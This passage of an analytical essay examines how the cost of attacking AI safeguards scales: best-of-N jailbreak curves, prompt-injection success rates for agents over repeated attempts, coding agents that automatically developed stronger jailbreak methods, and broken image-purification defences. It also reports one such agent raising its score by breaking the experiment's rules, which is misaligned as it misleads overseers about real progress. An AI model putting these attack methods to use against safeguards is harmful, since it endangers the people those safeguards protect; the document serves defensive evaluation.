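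A new attack can also require far less work than earlier ones, even if that work still grows exponentially. In July 2026 Anthropic announced that its researchers had used an AI model to find a better attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme. According to The Hacker News (2026), the estimated work of recovering a key in the smallest version fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, and the attack is still exponential. If each unit of work took a billionth of a second, the time would fall from 585 years to under five minutes. The two larger versions remain impractical to attack, and Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports no effect on systems in use. But if someone had built Garg and colleagues' classifier on the smallest version, it would have lost its protection even though their theorem still held.

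A proof that harmful inputs exist also doesn't show how often anyone will use one. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) proves a limit on filters that holds however much computing power they have. It applies to rules about what a text does, such as a ban on programs that would perform a harmful action when run. No algorithm can decide every case of that ban, so if the model can produce any text of any length, every filter enforcing it makes infinitely many mistakes.

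Those mistakes may still be extremely rare in use. Amer and colleagues point out that some finite list of outputs covers all but a millionth of what a model produces. A filter that passes only the permitted outputs on that list never lets a forbidden one through, and it wrongly blocks less than one output in a million. Such a filter exists for any rule, although no general method can construct it. An attacker can still aim for the rare cases. The expected loss then depends on how often someone attacks, how often the attack works and how much harm it does, and Amer and colleagues stress that their theorem does not provide any of these numbers.

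### What the theorems rule out

Theorists can reply that their results were never meant as forecasts. Ball and colleagues compare these results to findings in cryptography, where weaknesses that looked artificial have led to real thefts. In 2016, an attacker stole over $60 million by exploiting a seemingly contrived flaw in programs on the Ethereum blockchain. One theft doesn't show how often this happens, since contrived flaws that nobody exploits rarely make the news.

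Each theorem rules out a whole class of guarantee, however rare the attacks are. If Wolf and colleagues' assumptions hold, a developer can't promise that attackers will be unable to elicit a behaviour just because training made it rare. The vendor of a small filter can't promise that it will catch every harmful prompt to every model it might protect. Amer and colleagues advise rule-makers to specify a tolerated error rate against a stated adversary instead of demanding that a system never produce some kind of content.

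Without those guarantees, a defender may still be able to rely on attacks requiring too much computation. Garg and colleagues' construction is the only one discussed here that makes every attack on a fixed classifier computationally hard, and it requires inputs that somebody can sign and a signature scheme that attackers can't break. For other systems, none of these theorems establishes a minimum amount of computation for an attack, so a defender who relies on attacks being hard to compute has to keep measuring how much computation they take.

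## How quickly does success rise as the attacker spends more?

The simplest way to measure how hard a model is to break is to repeat an attack and count the tries. Suppose every try works with the same chance p, whatever happened on the earlier ones. The chance that N tries all fail is (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one works is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

If each try succeeds with probability p = 0.001, an attacker who makes 1,000 tries has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The first success takes 1/p tries on average, so a defence that halves p doubles the attacker's expected cost. A patient attacker is still very likely to succeed eventually. At p = 0.001, every 693 extra tries halve the chance that every try has failed, and after 10,000 tries that chance is about one in 22,000.

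### Why the last targets cost the most

Targets are rarely equally hard. A model may refuse one harmful request nine times in ten and another 9,999 times in 10,000. Suppose half of an attacker's targets have p = 0.1, a quarter have p = 0.01, an eighth have p = 0.001, and so on. The table compares this mixed set with a set in which every target has p = 0.001.

| Tries per target | Targets broken, all at p = 0.001 | Targets broken, mixed set |
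|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 35% |
| 100 | 10% | 67% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 84% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% | 92% |

In the mixed set, the unbroken share falls from 65% to 33%, then 16%, then 8%, roughly halving each time the number of tries grows tenfold. This is a power law: the unbroken share shrinks in proportion to N^(−b), with b about 0.3. Later successes therefore take far more tries than early ones. Among 15 targets from the four easiest groups, the eight easiest need 80 tries in total on average, the next four need 400, the next two need 2,000, and the last one needs 10,000, about four times as many as the other 14 together.

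Researchers had found that average success rates follow power laws, although by the formula above, failure on any single target falls exponentially, which is much faster. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) proved that, under mild conditions, the average follows a power law with exponent b exactly when the density of single-try success chances p across targets is proportional to p^(b−1) near zero. A smaller b means that more targets are nearly unbreakable and the average rises more slowly. If the chances were distributed evenly between 0 and 1, b would be 1, and doubling the tries would halve the failures.

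The hardest targets therefore determine the cost of a thorough attack, and they are the ones a tester learns least about. Someone who makes 100 tries per target will usually see no successes whether p is 0.0001 or 0.000001, although the second target costs an attacker a hundred times as much to break. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest fitting a distribution to the success rates on all the targets, including the number of targets with no successes, and forecasting from it. On simulated data, this method estimated the exponent with about a tenth of the relative error of fitting a line to the success curve.

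### The repeated-sampling results of 2024

Hughes, Price and colleagues produced the best-known curves of this kind in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024). They took 159 harmful requests and sent leading models up to 10,000 automatically altered versions of each. Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 0.6% of the requests when asked once with the unaltered text, 41% within 100 altered versions and 78% within 10,000. Within the same 10,000 versions, GPT-4o reached 89% and Gemini 1.5 Pro rose from 0% to 50%. They counted any answer with relevant harmful information as a success, even an incomplete one, so these rates are higher than the rates of fully useful answers.

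They fitted the results with

−ln(success rate) = a × N^(−b).

When success is close to 100%, the left side is almost equal to the failure rate, so this is the same power law as before. The exponent b was similar for many of the models, while a varied considerably. The models differed mainly in how well they resisted the first tries, and extra tries then increased success at a similar rate.

The two figures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 41% and 78%, imply that b is about 0.28. If the curve continued unchanged, reaching 95% would take about 3 million tries per request, 300 times as many as reaching 78%. Hughes and colleagues tested a shorter extrapolation, using only the first 1,000 tries on text to forecast success at 10,000. Their average error was 4.4 percentage points, but the forecasts were consistently too low for the models that ended with the highest success rates. Success on one small model,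 Llama 3 8B, rose faster than any power law. Schaeffer and colleagues explain that every request to it succeeded within the budget, so it had no group of very hard targets to slow the average.

The curves also depend on the attack. When Hughes and colleagues combined repeated sampling with another known method, the number of tries needed to reach a 74% success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 6,000 to 274. A prompt that had worked once worked again only about 20% of the time, so someone who copies it needs about five tries on average, even if finding it took thousands.

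### A physical model of the curve

Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, argues that the power law is only an approximation. The argument borrows from the physics of glass, where a particle sits in a trap until a random kick of heat carries it over the edge. In Biroli's version the trap is the model's tendency to refuse, and the chance that one altered version of a request works is

p = e^(−α − η/T), or 1 if that is smaller.

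Here α is the basic barrier for the request, and it follows a bell curve across requests. A second barrier, η, differs for each altered version, with small values common and large ones rare. T is the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model picks its words. A higher temperature makes η easier to cross but does not change α, and experiments at five temperatures matched this.

Averaging over the altered versions gives each request one effective barrier E, so a try works with chance e^(−E). E also follows roughly a bell curve, which has fewer extreme values than a power law requires. The exponent b therefore grows with the logarithm of N, and more slowly when the requests vary more in difficulty. In Biroli's data, b rose from 0.1 at two tries to above 2 at several hundred. If the commercial models of 2024 behaved the same way, the figure of 3 million tries is too high, and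 the last requests took many tries but fewer than the power law implies.

Other researchers had reported that the curve eventually changes from a power law to an exponential, as though the model's resistance had collapsed. Biroli attributes the change to short lists of test requests. With 400 requests, eventually only the hardest is still unbroken, and the average then follows that request's exponential curve. A longer list would have contained harder requests and postponed the change.

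For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 chat model, the fitted curve implies that the median request needs about 81 tries and a request two standard deviations harder needs about 2,750. For the 3-billion-parameter version, the spread is much narrower, with figures of 22 and 65. Biroli concludes that a wide spread helps a defender against attackers with large budgets, although attackers succeed on some easy requests early. That trade is good only if the hard requests are the dangerous ones, which developers would have to arrange, since the model of the curve does not account for how dangerous a request is.

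Biroli fitted the model to 100 altered versions of each request and used it to predict the results for up to 10,000. On the two Qwen chat models, the predicted share of unbroken requests was typically off by a factor of 1.2, against 1.7 to 2 for a rival model with a fixed exponent. This is good evidence about the shape of the curve. But the fit used 300 answers to each of the 100 versions, or 30,000 per request, three times as many as the run it predicted, so it doesn't save testers any work.

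The measured success rates are less reliable than the shape of the curve. In a blind check of the 3-billion-parameter model's answers, people agreed with only 14% of the main automated judge's "harmful" labels, compared with 79% of a stricter judge's. The trap model predicted equally well with the stricter judge's labels. All the language models tested had between 3 and 9 billion parameters, and in most runs Biroli added random noise to the model's internal representation of the request, which requires white-box access. The theory also assumes that the attacker learns nothing from a failed try.

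### When both sides spend compute

Better attackers learn from failed tries. Howe and colleagues tested one attack that only guesses, by adding random tokens to the input, and two that search for a working string. The first search attack is the gradient-guided method of Zou and colleagues. The second, BEAST, builds its string piece by piece without gradients.

Howe and colleagues ran these attacks against two families of models, Pythia (7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (half a billion to 14 billion). Most of the models were classifiers, trained for six tasks such as spotting spam, judging whether a film review was positive and checking whether two passwords matched. On a seventh task, Qwen2.5 chat models had to refuse harmful requests. Using classifiers let the researchers compare models across three orders of magnitude in size, because even the smallest did well on most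 tasks when nobody attacked.

Larger models without safety training were not reliably harder to break. On film reviews, the gradient-guided search succeeded against the smallest Pythia model almost every time and against the largest less than 20% of the time. On spam, increasing the model from 124 million to 6.7 billion parameters made it easier to break. On a task that compared word lengths, size made no difference. Among the chat models, which had received safety training, larger ones were harder to break.

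Attack success rose smoothly with compute on every kind of model, with or without adversarial training. To compare models of different sizes fairly, Howe and colleagues divided the compute spent on each attacked input by the model's pretraining compute. On the spam task with Pythia, an attack using a millionth of the pretraining compute succeeded about half the time. For the 6.7-billion-parameter model, trained on about 300 billion tokens, a millionth is about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ operations. At the GPU speed and rental price assumed earlier, that takes two minutes and costs seven cents.

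A little adversarial training changed this considerably. In each round, the developer attacks the current model, adds 200 new attacked examples to a pool, and trains the model on a mixture of attacked and ordinary text. Training that used a hundred-thousandth of the pretraining compute, about 70 cents' worth for the same model, cut the seven-cent attack's success rate to under 10%. Further rounds cut the success rate of an attack of fixed strength to below 5% for models of every size. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given success rate but more compute in total, because each round used more.

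Doubling the training compute less than doubled the compute an attacker needed, so the attacker gains if both sides keep doubling while the model's size stays fixed. The defender does even worse when the attack differs from the one used in training, although training against the gradient-guided search also protected models against BEAST, a weaker attack. Training against random tokens lowered the gradient-guided search's success on small models from above 95% to below 75%, but helped large models less. When the attacker moved the string from the end of the prompt to 90% of the way through, large models kept most of their resistance and small ones kept less.

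Howe and colleagues expect that attack will eventually take more compute than defence, because at larger model sizes the attacker had to use a larger share of the pretraining compute to overcome the same relative amount of adversarial training. For this to happen, the trend would have to continue beyond the sizes tested, with neither side finding a much more efficient method. They think forms of adversarial training that use less compute could shift the balance towards the defender. They didn't test the filters that companies put around their models.

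Comparing an attack's compute with the victim's training compute makes most sense when every attack has to start from scratch. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) studied an attack that could be reused. They trained a program to beat KataGo, a Go program that plays better than any human. Their program played Go badly, but it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings by luring it into serious blunders. The attack also worked on other superhuman Go programs without further training. Human experts then learned to carry it out without a computer's help, so the compute used in the original training was no barrier to them. The weakness remained even in versions of KataGo that had trained against the attack.

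### Buying resistance with reasoning time

Zaremba and colleagues found that many attacks on clearly defined tasks stopped working when models reasoned for longer. They also had forty people try to make o1-preview break its content rules at five levels of reasoning, without knowing which level they faced. Each successful attack took an average of 11.0 attempts at the lowest level, about 16 at the three middle levels and 22.6 at the highest.

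Doubling the number of attempts an attacker needs makes casual misuse more tedious, but by the repeated-try formula, someone prepared to make 50 independent attempts would still succeed 99% of the time at the lowest level and 90% at the highest. The benefit may also level off. When the testers reused prompts that had worked at other levels, 36% worked at the lowest level, compared with 21%, 20% and 19% at the top three.

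On the requests for harmful help, where attackers exploited gaps in the policy, an automated attacker with up to 25 attempts per request succeeded quickly at every level of reasoning. Part of this was measurement error, because the automated grader counted some general information as harmful help even though it broke none of the model's rules. In another test, the attacker could directly set some of the numbers that the model reads in place of words, which no ordinary user can do. Extra reasoning helped the model resist this attack, but an attacker who controlled enough of these numbers still did well at every level tested.

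At every level but the lowest, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases where the model reasoned longest than in the median case. Zaremba and colleagues think the model gets stuck in unproductive loops, and they warn that attackers could cause this deliberately. Long reasoning may not be the cause, since a difficult attack could both lengthen the reasoning and succeed more often. Even so, a developer can't assume that a model was safer in an individual case because it reasoned for longer.

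All of this assumed that the attacker couldn't see the reasoning. Wu and Xiang (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, tested the same idea on smaller open models, including DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3. Forcing these models to reason for longer also made them more robust when the reasoning was hidden, but consistently made them less robust when attackers could read it. The repeated-try formula may partly explain this. If each step has a small chance of revealing something harmful or secret, a longer chain gives the attacker more chances. Hiding the reasoning only partly solves the problem. Wu and Xiang point out that attackers can sometimes extract it, and that a model which uses tools while it reasons remains exposed.

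*Get RICH or Die Scaling* finds that extra reasoning helps models more when they are already robust. It hypothesizes that reasoning helps more when the attacked input resembles the model's training data. Consistent with this, less robust models began to benefit when the experimenters allowed only smaller changes to the input.

### Agents that meet many attacks

Repeated attempts matter most for AI agents, which read web pages, emails and files and then act on them. Anyone who can write text that an agent will read can try a prompt injection, which hides an instruction in the text so that the agent mistakes it for one from its user. Some developers now publish how the attacker's success rate rises with the number of attempts.

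The table below covers five configurations of Anthropic's Claude models. The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, the Opus 4.8 figures from Anthropic's Opus 4.8 *System Card* (2026), and the rest from Anthropic's Fable 5.1 *System Card* (2026). The last column is calculated from the single-attempt rate, as if every test scenario were equally hard.

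| Model and test | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | Most attempts tested | If all scenarios were equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, strong attacks | 4.7% | 33.6% | 63% at 100 | 99% |
| Opus 4.8, coding, adaptive attacker | 7.0% | not given | 57.5% at 200 | over 99.9% |
| Opus 4.8, same test with extra safeguards | 2.1% | not given | 37.5% at 200 | 99% |
| Opus 5, known attacks | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% at 15 | 5.8% |
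| Fable 5.1, known attacks | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% at 15 | 1.5% |

The tests used different attacks, so the table can't be used to rank the models. In every row, success rose less than the equal-chances formula predicts, and over 100 or 200 attempts it rose far less. In some scenarios the attack succeeded within a few attempts, and in others it still hadn't succeeded by the last one, as in the mixed set at the start.

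The type of attacker made a large difference. On a benchmark of known attacks on agents that use tools, attacks on Opus 4.8 with extended thinking succeeded in 9.6% of cases within 100 attempts. Anthropic considers that benchmark too easy for current models because its attacks date from earlier ones. For the coding test, the security company Gray Swan trained an automated attacker against several older Claude models. Given 200 attempts to refine its attack, it broke more than half of the scenarios. For the older Opus 4.6, the success rate varied just as much with the setting. According to VentureBeat, no attack on it worked in 200 attempts at coding, but when it operated a computer through the screen, the success rate rose from 17.8% at one attempt to 78.6% at 200.

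A safeguard can also look more effective at one attempt than at 200. On the coding test, the extra safeguards cut the attack success rate against Opus 4.8 by 70% at one attempt but by only 35% at 200. When the model operated a computer through the screen, the safeguards lowered the single-attempt rate from 7.1% to 5.1% and made no significant difference at 200, though a moderate effect would be hard to see with only 14 test cases. They worked much better in web browsing. With ten attempts in each of 129 environments, the attacks broke 62.8% of the environments without the safeguards and 3.9% with them. But the testers had developed those attacks against the previous model, Opus 4.7, and someone working directly against Opus 4.8 and its safeguards might find better ones.

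How much this rise matters to an agent's owner depends on what the attacker wants. An attacker who needs one particular company's data has to break that company's agent, which may be one of the hard cases. An attacker who will take anybody's data can send the same email to many people and doesn't care which agents it works on. At the 0.1% rate measured for Fable 5.1, an email to 1,000 inboxes would compromise one agent on average, and each additional thousand would add another. If the agents fail independently, the chance that at least one of 1,000 is compromised is 63%. If they are all set up alike and react in the same way, there is a 0.1% chance that all of them fail, and otherwise none does. The risk also builds over time. An agent that faces one independent attack a day, each with a 0.1% chance of working, has a 31% chance of being compromised at least once within a year.

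Buyers can't make this calculation for most products. VentureBeat compared developers' documents from spring 2026 and found that Anthropic reported attack success by number of attempts, OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5, and Google published no prompt-injection benchmark for Gemini 3.

A long record of failed attacks is only limited evidence that a system is secure. Willison (2026) discussed an assistant that had withstood 6,000 attempts, but still advised against using such systems where a successful injection could do irreversible damage. If the attempts were independent and equally good, 6,000 failures would show with 95% confidence that each attempt's chance of success is below about one in 2,000. At that limit, another 2,000 attempts would have a 63% chance of producing at least one success. Willison also points out that the failures don't rule out success by someone with a more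 sophisticated approach.

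## How long does a cost barrier last?

A defender who relies on attacks being expensive needs to know how quickly they are getting cheaper.

Suppose the price of an attack halves every h years. If the attack costs C today, it will cost C × 2^(−t/h) after t years, and it starts to pay once the price falls to V, the attacker's gain from one target. That happens after

T = h × log₂(C/V)

years. If C is $100,000, V is $1,000 and h is six months, the price has to halve 6.6 times, so the barrier lasts about 3.3 years.

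An attacker who can reuse the attack on n targets spends C/n on each, so C/n replaces C in the formula. Doubling n shortens the barrier's life by h. The table shows the result for the same C and V.

| Price halves every | 1 target | 10 targets | 50 targets | 100 targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.7 years | 10 months | 3 months | none |
| 6 months | 3.3 years | 1.7 years | 6 months | none |
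| 2 years | 13.3 years | 6.6 years | 2 years | none |

A barrier's duration grows only with the logarithm of the attack's cost. With a six-month halving time, a defence that makes the attack ten times as expensive adds 1.7 years, and a discovery that makes it ten times cheaper immediately removes 1.7 years. The halving rates from separate causes add together. If cheaper hardware alone would halve the cost every two years and better methods alone would halve it every year, together they halve it 1.5 times a year, or every eight months. A rising V shortens the barrier's duration in the same way.

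The six-month halving time is only an assumption. The evidence on real ones is patchy, and it differs a great deal between the causes.

### Cheaper hardware and cheaper models

Hardware is the slowest of the factors that lower an attack's cost. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* estimated that hardware costs fall 30% a year, which halves them about every 1.9 years. At that rate, the cost of an attack would take about 13 years to fall from $100,000 to $1,000.

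The price of access to models has fallen much faster. The same report found that the price of running a model as capable as GPT-3.5 fell 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024, halving about every three months. That helps an attacker who uses a second model to reword requests or judge the answers. It helps less with the price of querying the target, because the figure is for a fixed level of ability, and an attacker who wants expert help from the newest model has to pay what that model costs.

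Falling prices help defenders too. If chips become half as expensive, a developer can afford to let a hosted model reason for twice as long, which may restore some of the cost of attacking it. But nobody can add protection to a copy of a model that an attacker has already downloaded.

### Better search, some of it by AI

Better methods can make attacks cheaper even if hardware stays the same, and AI systems have begun to find such methods. *Claudini* (2026) describes an experiment in which coding agents developed attacks on language models. Each agent received 33 published search methods, their past results and a script that scored new methods on a fixed compute budget. The agent then repeatedly proposed a variant, tested it and looked at the result, largely without human help.

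One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open-weights model from OpenAI that checks messages against a safety policy. The researchers tested the finished methods on 40 requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons that the agent had not seen. The best published method got 47.5% of them past the filter. The agent's best method got 80% past on the same budget, and a method from a second, independent run got 75% past.

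The budget was 3 × 10¹⁷ operations per attack, or about $1.67 at the GPU speed and rental price assumed earlier. Dividing this by the success rates gives a cost of about $3.50 per success with the old method and $2.10 with the new one, a modest reduction of 40%. The gain is larger on the difficult requests, since the number for which the attack still failed after using the full budget fell from 21 to 8.

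Developing the method cost very little. Each run consisted of 100 trials, each allowed 10¹⁵ operations to attack a single practice request, for a total of about 10¹⁷ operations, or 56 cents of GPU time. The agent's fee was extra and probably much larger, but the agent replaced expert time, which had been the attacker's hardest cost to reduce.

The agents still depended on human ideas. Most of their progress came from combining published methods and adjusting their settings, and they did much worse when they started with only one method. Late in one run, the agent began raising its score by breaking the rules, for example by making the attack string longer than allowed, and those gains disappeared on new requests. *Claudini* reports no fundamentally new algorithm and no sudden, large increase in jailbreak strength. All the attacks also require the target model's weights.

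One experiment can't establish a halving time, but it does suggest that a defender should expect small improvements to arrive more often, because an agent can go on recombining old methods for as long as someone pays for it. Withdrawing one company's model wouldn't prevent this, because Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, produced attacks about as good as those of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Agents have been less successful against defences that need individual study. *Claudini* notes that on a benchmark of 75 defences for image classifiers, the best agents succeeded 21% of the time against real defences and 75% of the time against simplified exercises.

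### Reuse and transfer

Reusing a published method can cut the cost of an attack to almost nothing, without any new discovery. In 2026, Ehghaghi and colleagues tested eight ready-made templates for disguising a request, taken from a 2023 paper. Within ten tries, the templates still worked on 94% of 200 harmful requests to the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, and on 83% for a newer 4-billion-parameter model with extra safety training. An automated judge decided what counted as success, so some of these answers may have been harmless.

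People who copy these templates don't have to invent them, so for them C is close to zero from the start. A developer can make published templates useless by training a model against them, but these results suggest that at least some developers of smaller open models hadn't done so thoroughly.

In Ehghaghi and colleagues' test, attacks transferred from a small open model worked on 15% of requests. Transfer makes an attack much cheaper when it works, but saves nothing on the other requests. An attacker who would accept any of a hundred answers can therefore get about 15 of them cheaply, while one who needs a particular answer will probably have to find another method.

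A search method transfers to new models better than the attack strings it finds. In another *Claudini* experiment, the agents developed methods for making three open models of about 7 billion parameters produce random tokens. The researchers then ran these methods on Meta-SecAlign-70B, a larger model whose developers had trained it to ignore instructions planted in untrusted text. The best methods succeeded in all 50 test cases, while the best published method, after automatic tuning, succeeded in 82%. Each attack had a budget of 10¹⁸ operations, or about $5.60. The attacker still needs the large model's weights to run the method, but can do the expensive work of developing it on small models.

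### A defence that was slow to attack

One image defence owed its reputation partly to the difficulty of testing it. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) proposed cleaning every picture before classifying it. The defender adds enough random noise to drown out the attacker's pattern, then removes the noise in many small steps using a diffusion model, a network that learns to produce pictures from noise. An ordinary classifier then classifies the cleaned picture.

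To attack this defence, someone has to compute gradients back through all the cleaning steps, and storing every intermediate result takes an impractical amount of memory. The noise also differs each time, so the attacker has to average over many random draws. Nie and colleagues reconstructed the intermediate results instead of storing them, but the attacks still took so much computation that they tested the defence on only 512 small photographs from ten categories. The attacks could change each colour value by at most 8 out of 255. Under these attacks, the classifier got 70.64% right, about five percentage points more than the best earlier method trained on the same data.

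Jain and colleagues argued in 2023 that making attacks require more computation should count as protection, and they cited this defence as an example. They wrote that nobody had broken it, although two analyses suggested that it was insecure and "only" too computationally taxing to attack.

An attack that needed less computation appeared ten months after the defence. In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) calculated gradients through a shortened version of the cleaning process, which removes the same amount of noise in fewer steps and fits in memory. In their tests, the classifier was 74.38% accurate when the attack used the original method's gradients and 46.84% accurate when it used theirs, so their attack was also stronger. The original method had introduced numerical errors that misled the attack.

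Later researchers found ways to calculate the full gradient. Kang, Song and Li (2023), in *DiffAttack*, worked through the cleaning one segment at a time, which used less than a tenth of the memory of an earlier approach. Li, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *ADBM*, used 200 search steps, 20 random draws per step and 100 cleaning steps per draw, which meant running the diffusion network 400,000 times for each picture. Doubling the search steps or the random draws did not meaningfully change the result.

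Li and colleagues also tested whether the long cleaning process was useful. With a faster way of removing noise, the classifier got 41.21% of pictures right after 100 cleaning steps and 41.41% after one. Using 100 steps instead of one makes both the attacker and the defender do a hundred times as much work, but it adds no protection against an attacker who does that work.

Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, corrected several programming errors in earlier gradient calculations and questioned how others had counted successful attacks. Most tests had cleaned the finished attack image once, but a real attacker can often submit the same image repeatedly until the random noise happens to help, as Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) had also pointed out in *DiffHammer*. Kassis and colleagues therefore counted an attack as successful if any of ten cleanings failed. They also tested a stronger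 defence that cleans ten copies and takes a majority vote, which requires ten times as much computation from the defender.

Finally, they limited how different the picture looked, using a standard measure of visual similarity, instead of how much each colour value changed. This allowed smooth changes across neighbouring pixels, which the cleaning is worse at removing.

| Test | Attack and scoring | Still classified correctly |
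|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | Reconstructed gradients | 70.64% |
| Lee and Kim | Gradients of a shortened cleaning | 46.84% |
| Kang and colleagues | Full gradients, in segments | 46.88% |
| Li and colleagues | Full gradients, 400,000 network runs | 45.83% |
| Kassis and colleagues | One failure in ten is enough | 17.19% |
| Kassis and colleagues | Majority vote of ten | 39.45% |
| Kassis and colleagues | Smooth changes, majority vote | 3.13% |

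More efficient or more accurate attacks explain only part of this fall, from about 71% to about 46%. The figure stayed there when researchers used more computation under the original rules. The further drop to 17% comes mostly from letting the attacker try again. The last row isn't comparable with the others because it has a different limit on changes to the picture, and Kassis and colleagues also used a larger classifier than the earlier tests in the table. The defence partly resisted the attack it was built for, but its reported robustness was about 25 percentage points too high.

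A related defence called MimicDiffusion fared worse. Its reported accuracy under attack was 92.67%, but the attack used in that test needed a kind of derivative that standard software leaves out. When Kassis and colleagues added the missing derivative, accuracy fell to 25.78% with a majority vote, and to 2.73% if one failure among 128 cleanings counted as a successful attack.

Researchers have continued to improve diffusion purification. *TARO* (2026) reports that the standard version scores 0.0% against the attack with smooth changes, while its own version does substantially better. Given what happened to the original, it would be sensible to wait for independent tests.

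### How cryptographers deal with falling prices

Cryptographers have dealt with falling hardware prices for much longer, and have mostly managed to replace their systems in time. The cipher DES, a US standard from 1977, had a 56-bit key, which allows about 7 × 10¹⁶ possibilities. By 1998, hardware had become cheap enough to find a key just by trying possibilities, with no mathematical shortcut. That year the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that did so in 56 hours.

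The remedy was a longer key. Moving from 56 bits to 128 multiplies the computation needed to try every key by 2⁷², and each added bit extends the lifetime T by the time hardware prices take to halve. If they halve every 1.9 years, 72 more bits would add about 140 years. The diffusion defence had no comparable setting, because extra cleaning steps increased the defender's computation in the same proportion as the attacker's.

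Longer keys help only while trying every key remains the best attack. Better mathematics can cut the cost of an attack faster than better computers alone, as happened with SHA-1, a function that computes a short fingerprint of a file. Someone who can find a collision, meaning two files with the same fingerprint, may be able to pass off a forged document as genuine. In 2012 the cryptographer Bruce Schneier published an estimate by Jesse Walker that a collision would cost $2.77 million that year and $43,000 by 2021, a halving every 18 months, roughly as computers improved. In January 2020, Gaëtan Leurent and Thomas Peyrin put the cost at $11,000. It had halved about once every 11 months because researchers had also improved the attack. NIST had deprecated SHA-1 in 2011, six years before anyone published a collision.

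The lattice results of November 2026 are at a much earlier stage. Lattice problems involve finding particular points in a grid with hundreds of dimensions or more. Two of NIST's new standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on such problems to resist future quantum computers. Anthropic found a quantum algorithm for some of these problems with the help of unreleased AI models. The algorithm's running time grows much more slowly with key size than that of earlier attacks, because it exploits the regular structure that makes these standards efficient.

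The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) distinguished this growth rate from the amount of computation needed at today's key sizes. At those sizes, the new attack needs vastly more computation than the best earlier ones, which are already far beyond practical reach. It also needs a large quantum computer. Invented numbers show how both findings can be true. Suppose an old attack takes 2^(0.3n) steps and a new one takes 2^((log₂ n)³). At n = 1,024, the old attack takes about 2³⁰⁷ steps and the new one 2¹⁰⁰⁰. At n = 8,192, the new attack takes fewer steps, 2²¹⁹⁷ compared with about 2²⁴⁵⁸. Improving the new attack may bring the size at which it overtakes the old one closer to the sizes in use.

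The Cryptography Incident Review Group expects improvements soon, but doesn't know whether they will reduce the resources needed to break the standards. It recommends continuing the move to them, because a quantum computer could break the older systems with far fewer resources than the new attack needs. It also advises users to choose the highest security level they can support, combine schemes based on different mathematics, and build systems that let them quickly replace a single scheme. NIST's *Statement on Implications of Recent Research on Cryptographic Security*, published on 3 December, says the agency has assessed the results and remains confident in its standards. According to Newsroom America's *Anthropic Reports Advance in Lattice Cryptography, Says Current Security Systems Unaffected* (2026), Anthropic still considers the two standards among the strongest available but has less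 long-term confidence in structured lattices.

This response was possible because cryptographers could state how much work the attack takes at a given key size, compare that amount with a published target, and recommend alternatives. AI developers usually have no agreed target of this kind, and a new jailbreak typically works on the deployed model from the day someone finds it.

Replacing a system also takes time. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that now protects the internet. The weaknesses don't affect the new standards and pose no immediate threat to the public, but both companies now plan to replace their own systems in the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now. Work on replacing any system has to begin while its remaining lifetime T is still longer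 than the replacement will take. Encrypted messages need a further margin, because someone can record them now and decrypt them later. A company that hosts an AI model may be able to replace a weak safeguard within days or weeks. If it has released the weights, the original safeguards have to last as long as anyone has a harmful use for that model.

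## When do query limits and account bans add to the price?

A company that hosts its own model can close attackers' accounts, a defense that stops working once the weights are public. Each query to a hosted model therefore carries both a fee, usually a fraction of a cent, and a risk that a filter will flag the query as misuse, which may lead the company to close the account. The expected loss from this risk can be much larger than the fee, but a count of total queries leaves it out.

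### Counting flags as well as queries

Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, combined the two prices in one formula:

cost = all queries × c₀ + flagged queries × c₁,

where c₀ is the base cost of any query and c₁ is the extra cost of a flag. They then measured several published attacks on an image classifier, in which the attacker sees only the classifier's decision on each altered picture. The pictures were harmless, so they counted a query as flagged whenever the classifier still gave the label that the attacker wanted to avoid.

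The table shows the median number of queries needed to reach a change of a set size. Some attacks limit the overall change to the picture, and others limit the change to any one colour value. The total queries for the two redesigned attacks are calculated from ratios that Debenedetti and colleagues report.

| Attack | Limit on the change | All queries | Flagged queries | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
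| OPT | Whole picture | 9,731 | 4,975 | 51% |
| Boundary | Whole picture | 4,555 | 3,843 | 84% |
| Sign-OPT | Whole picture | 2,873 | 1,528 | 53% |
| HopSkipJump | Whole picture | 1,752 | 953 | 54% |
| HopSkipJump, redesigned | Whole picture | about 1.1 million | 611 | 0.05% |
| HopSkipJump | Each value | 3,591 | 1,789 | 50% |
| RayS | Each value | 328 | 244 | 74% |
| RayS, redesigned | Each value | about 390 | 103 | 26% |

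At least half the queries in every published attack drew a flag. Boundary uses less than half as many queries as OPT but draws only 23% fewer flags, so it loses most of its advantage against a system that bans people for flags.

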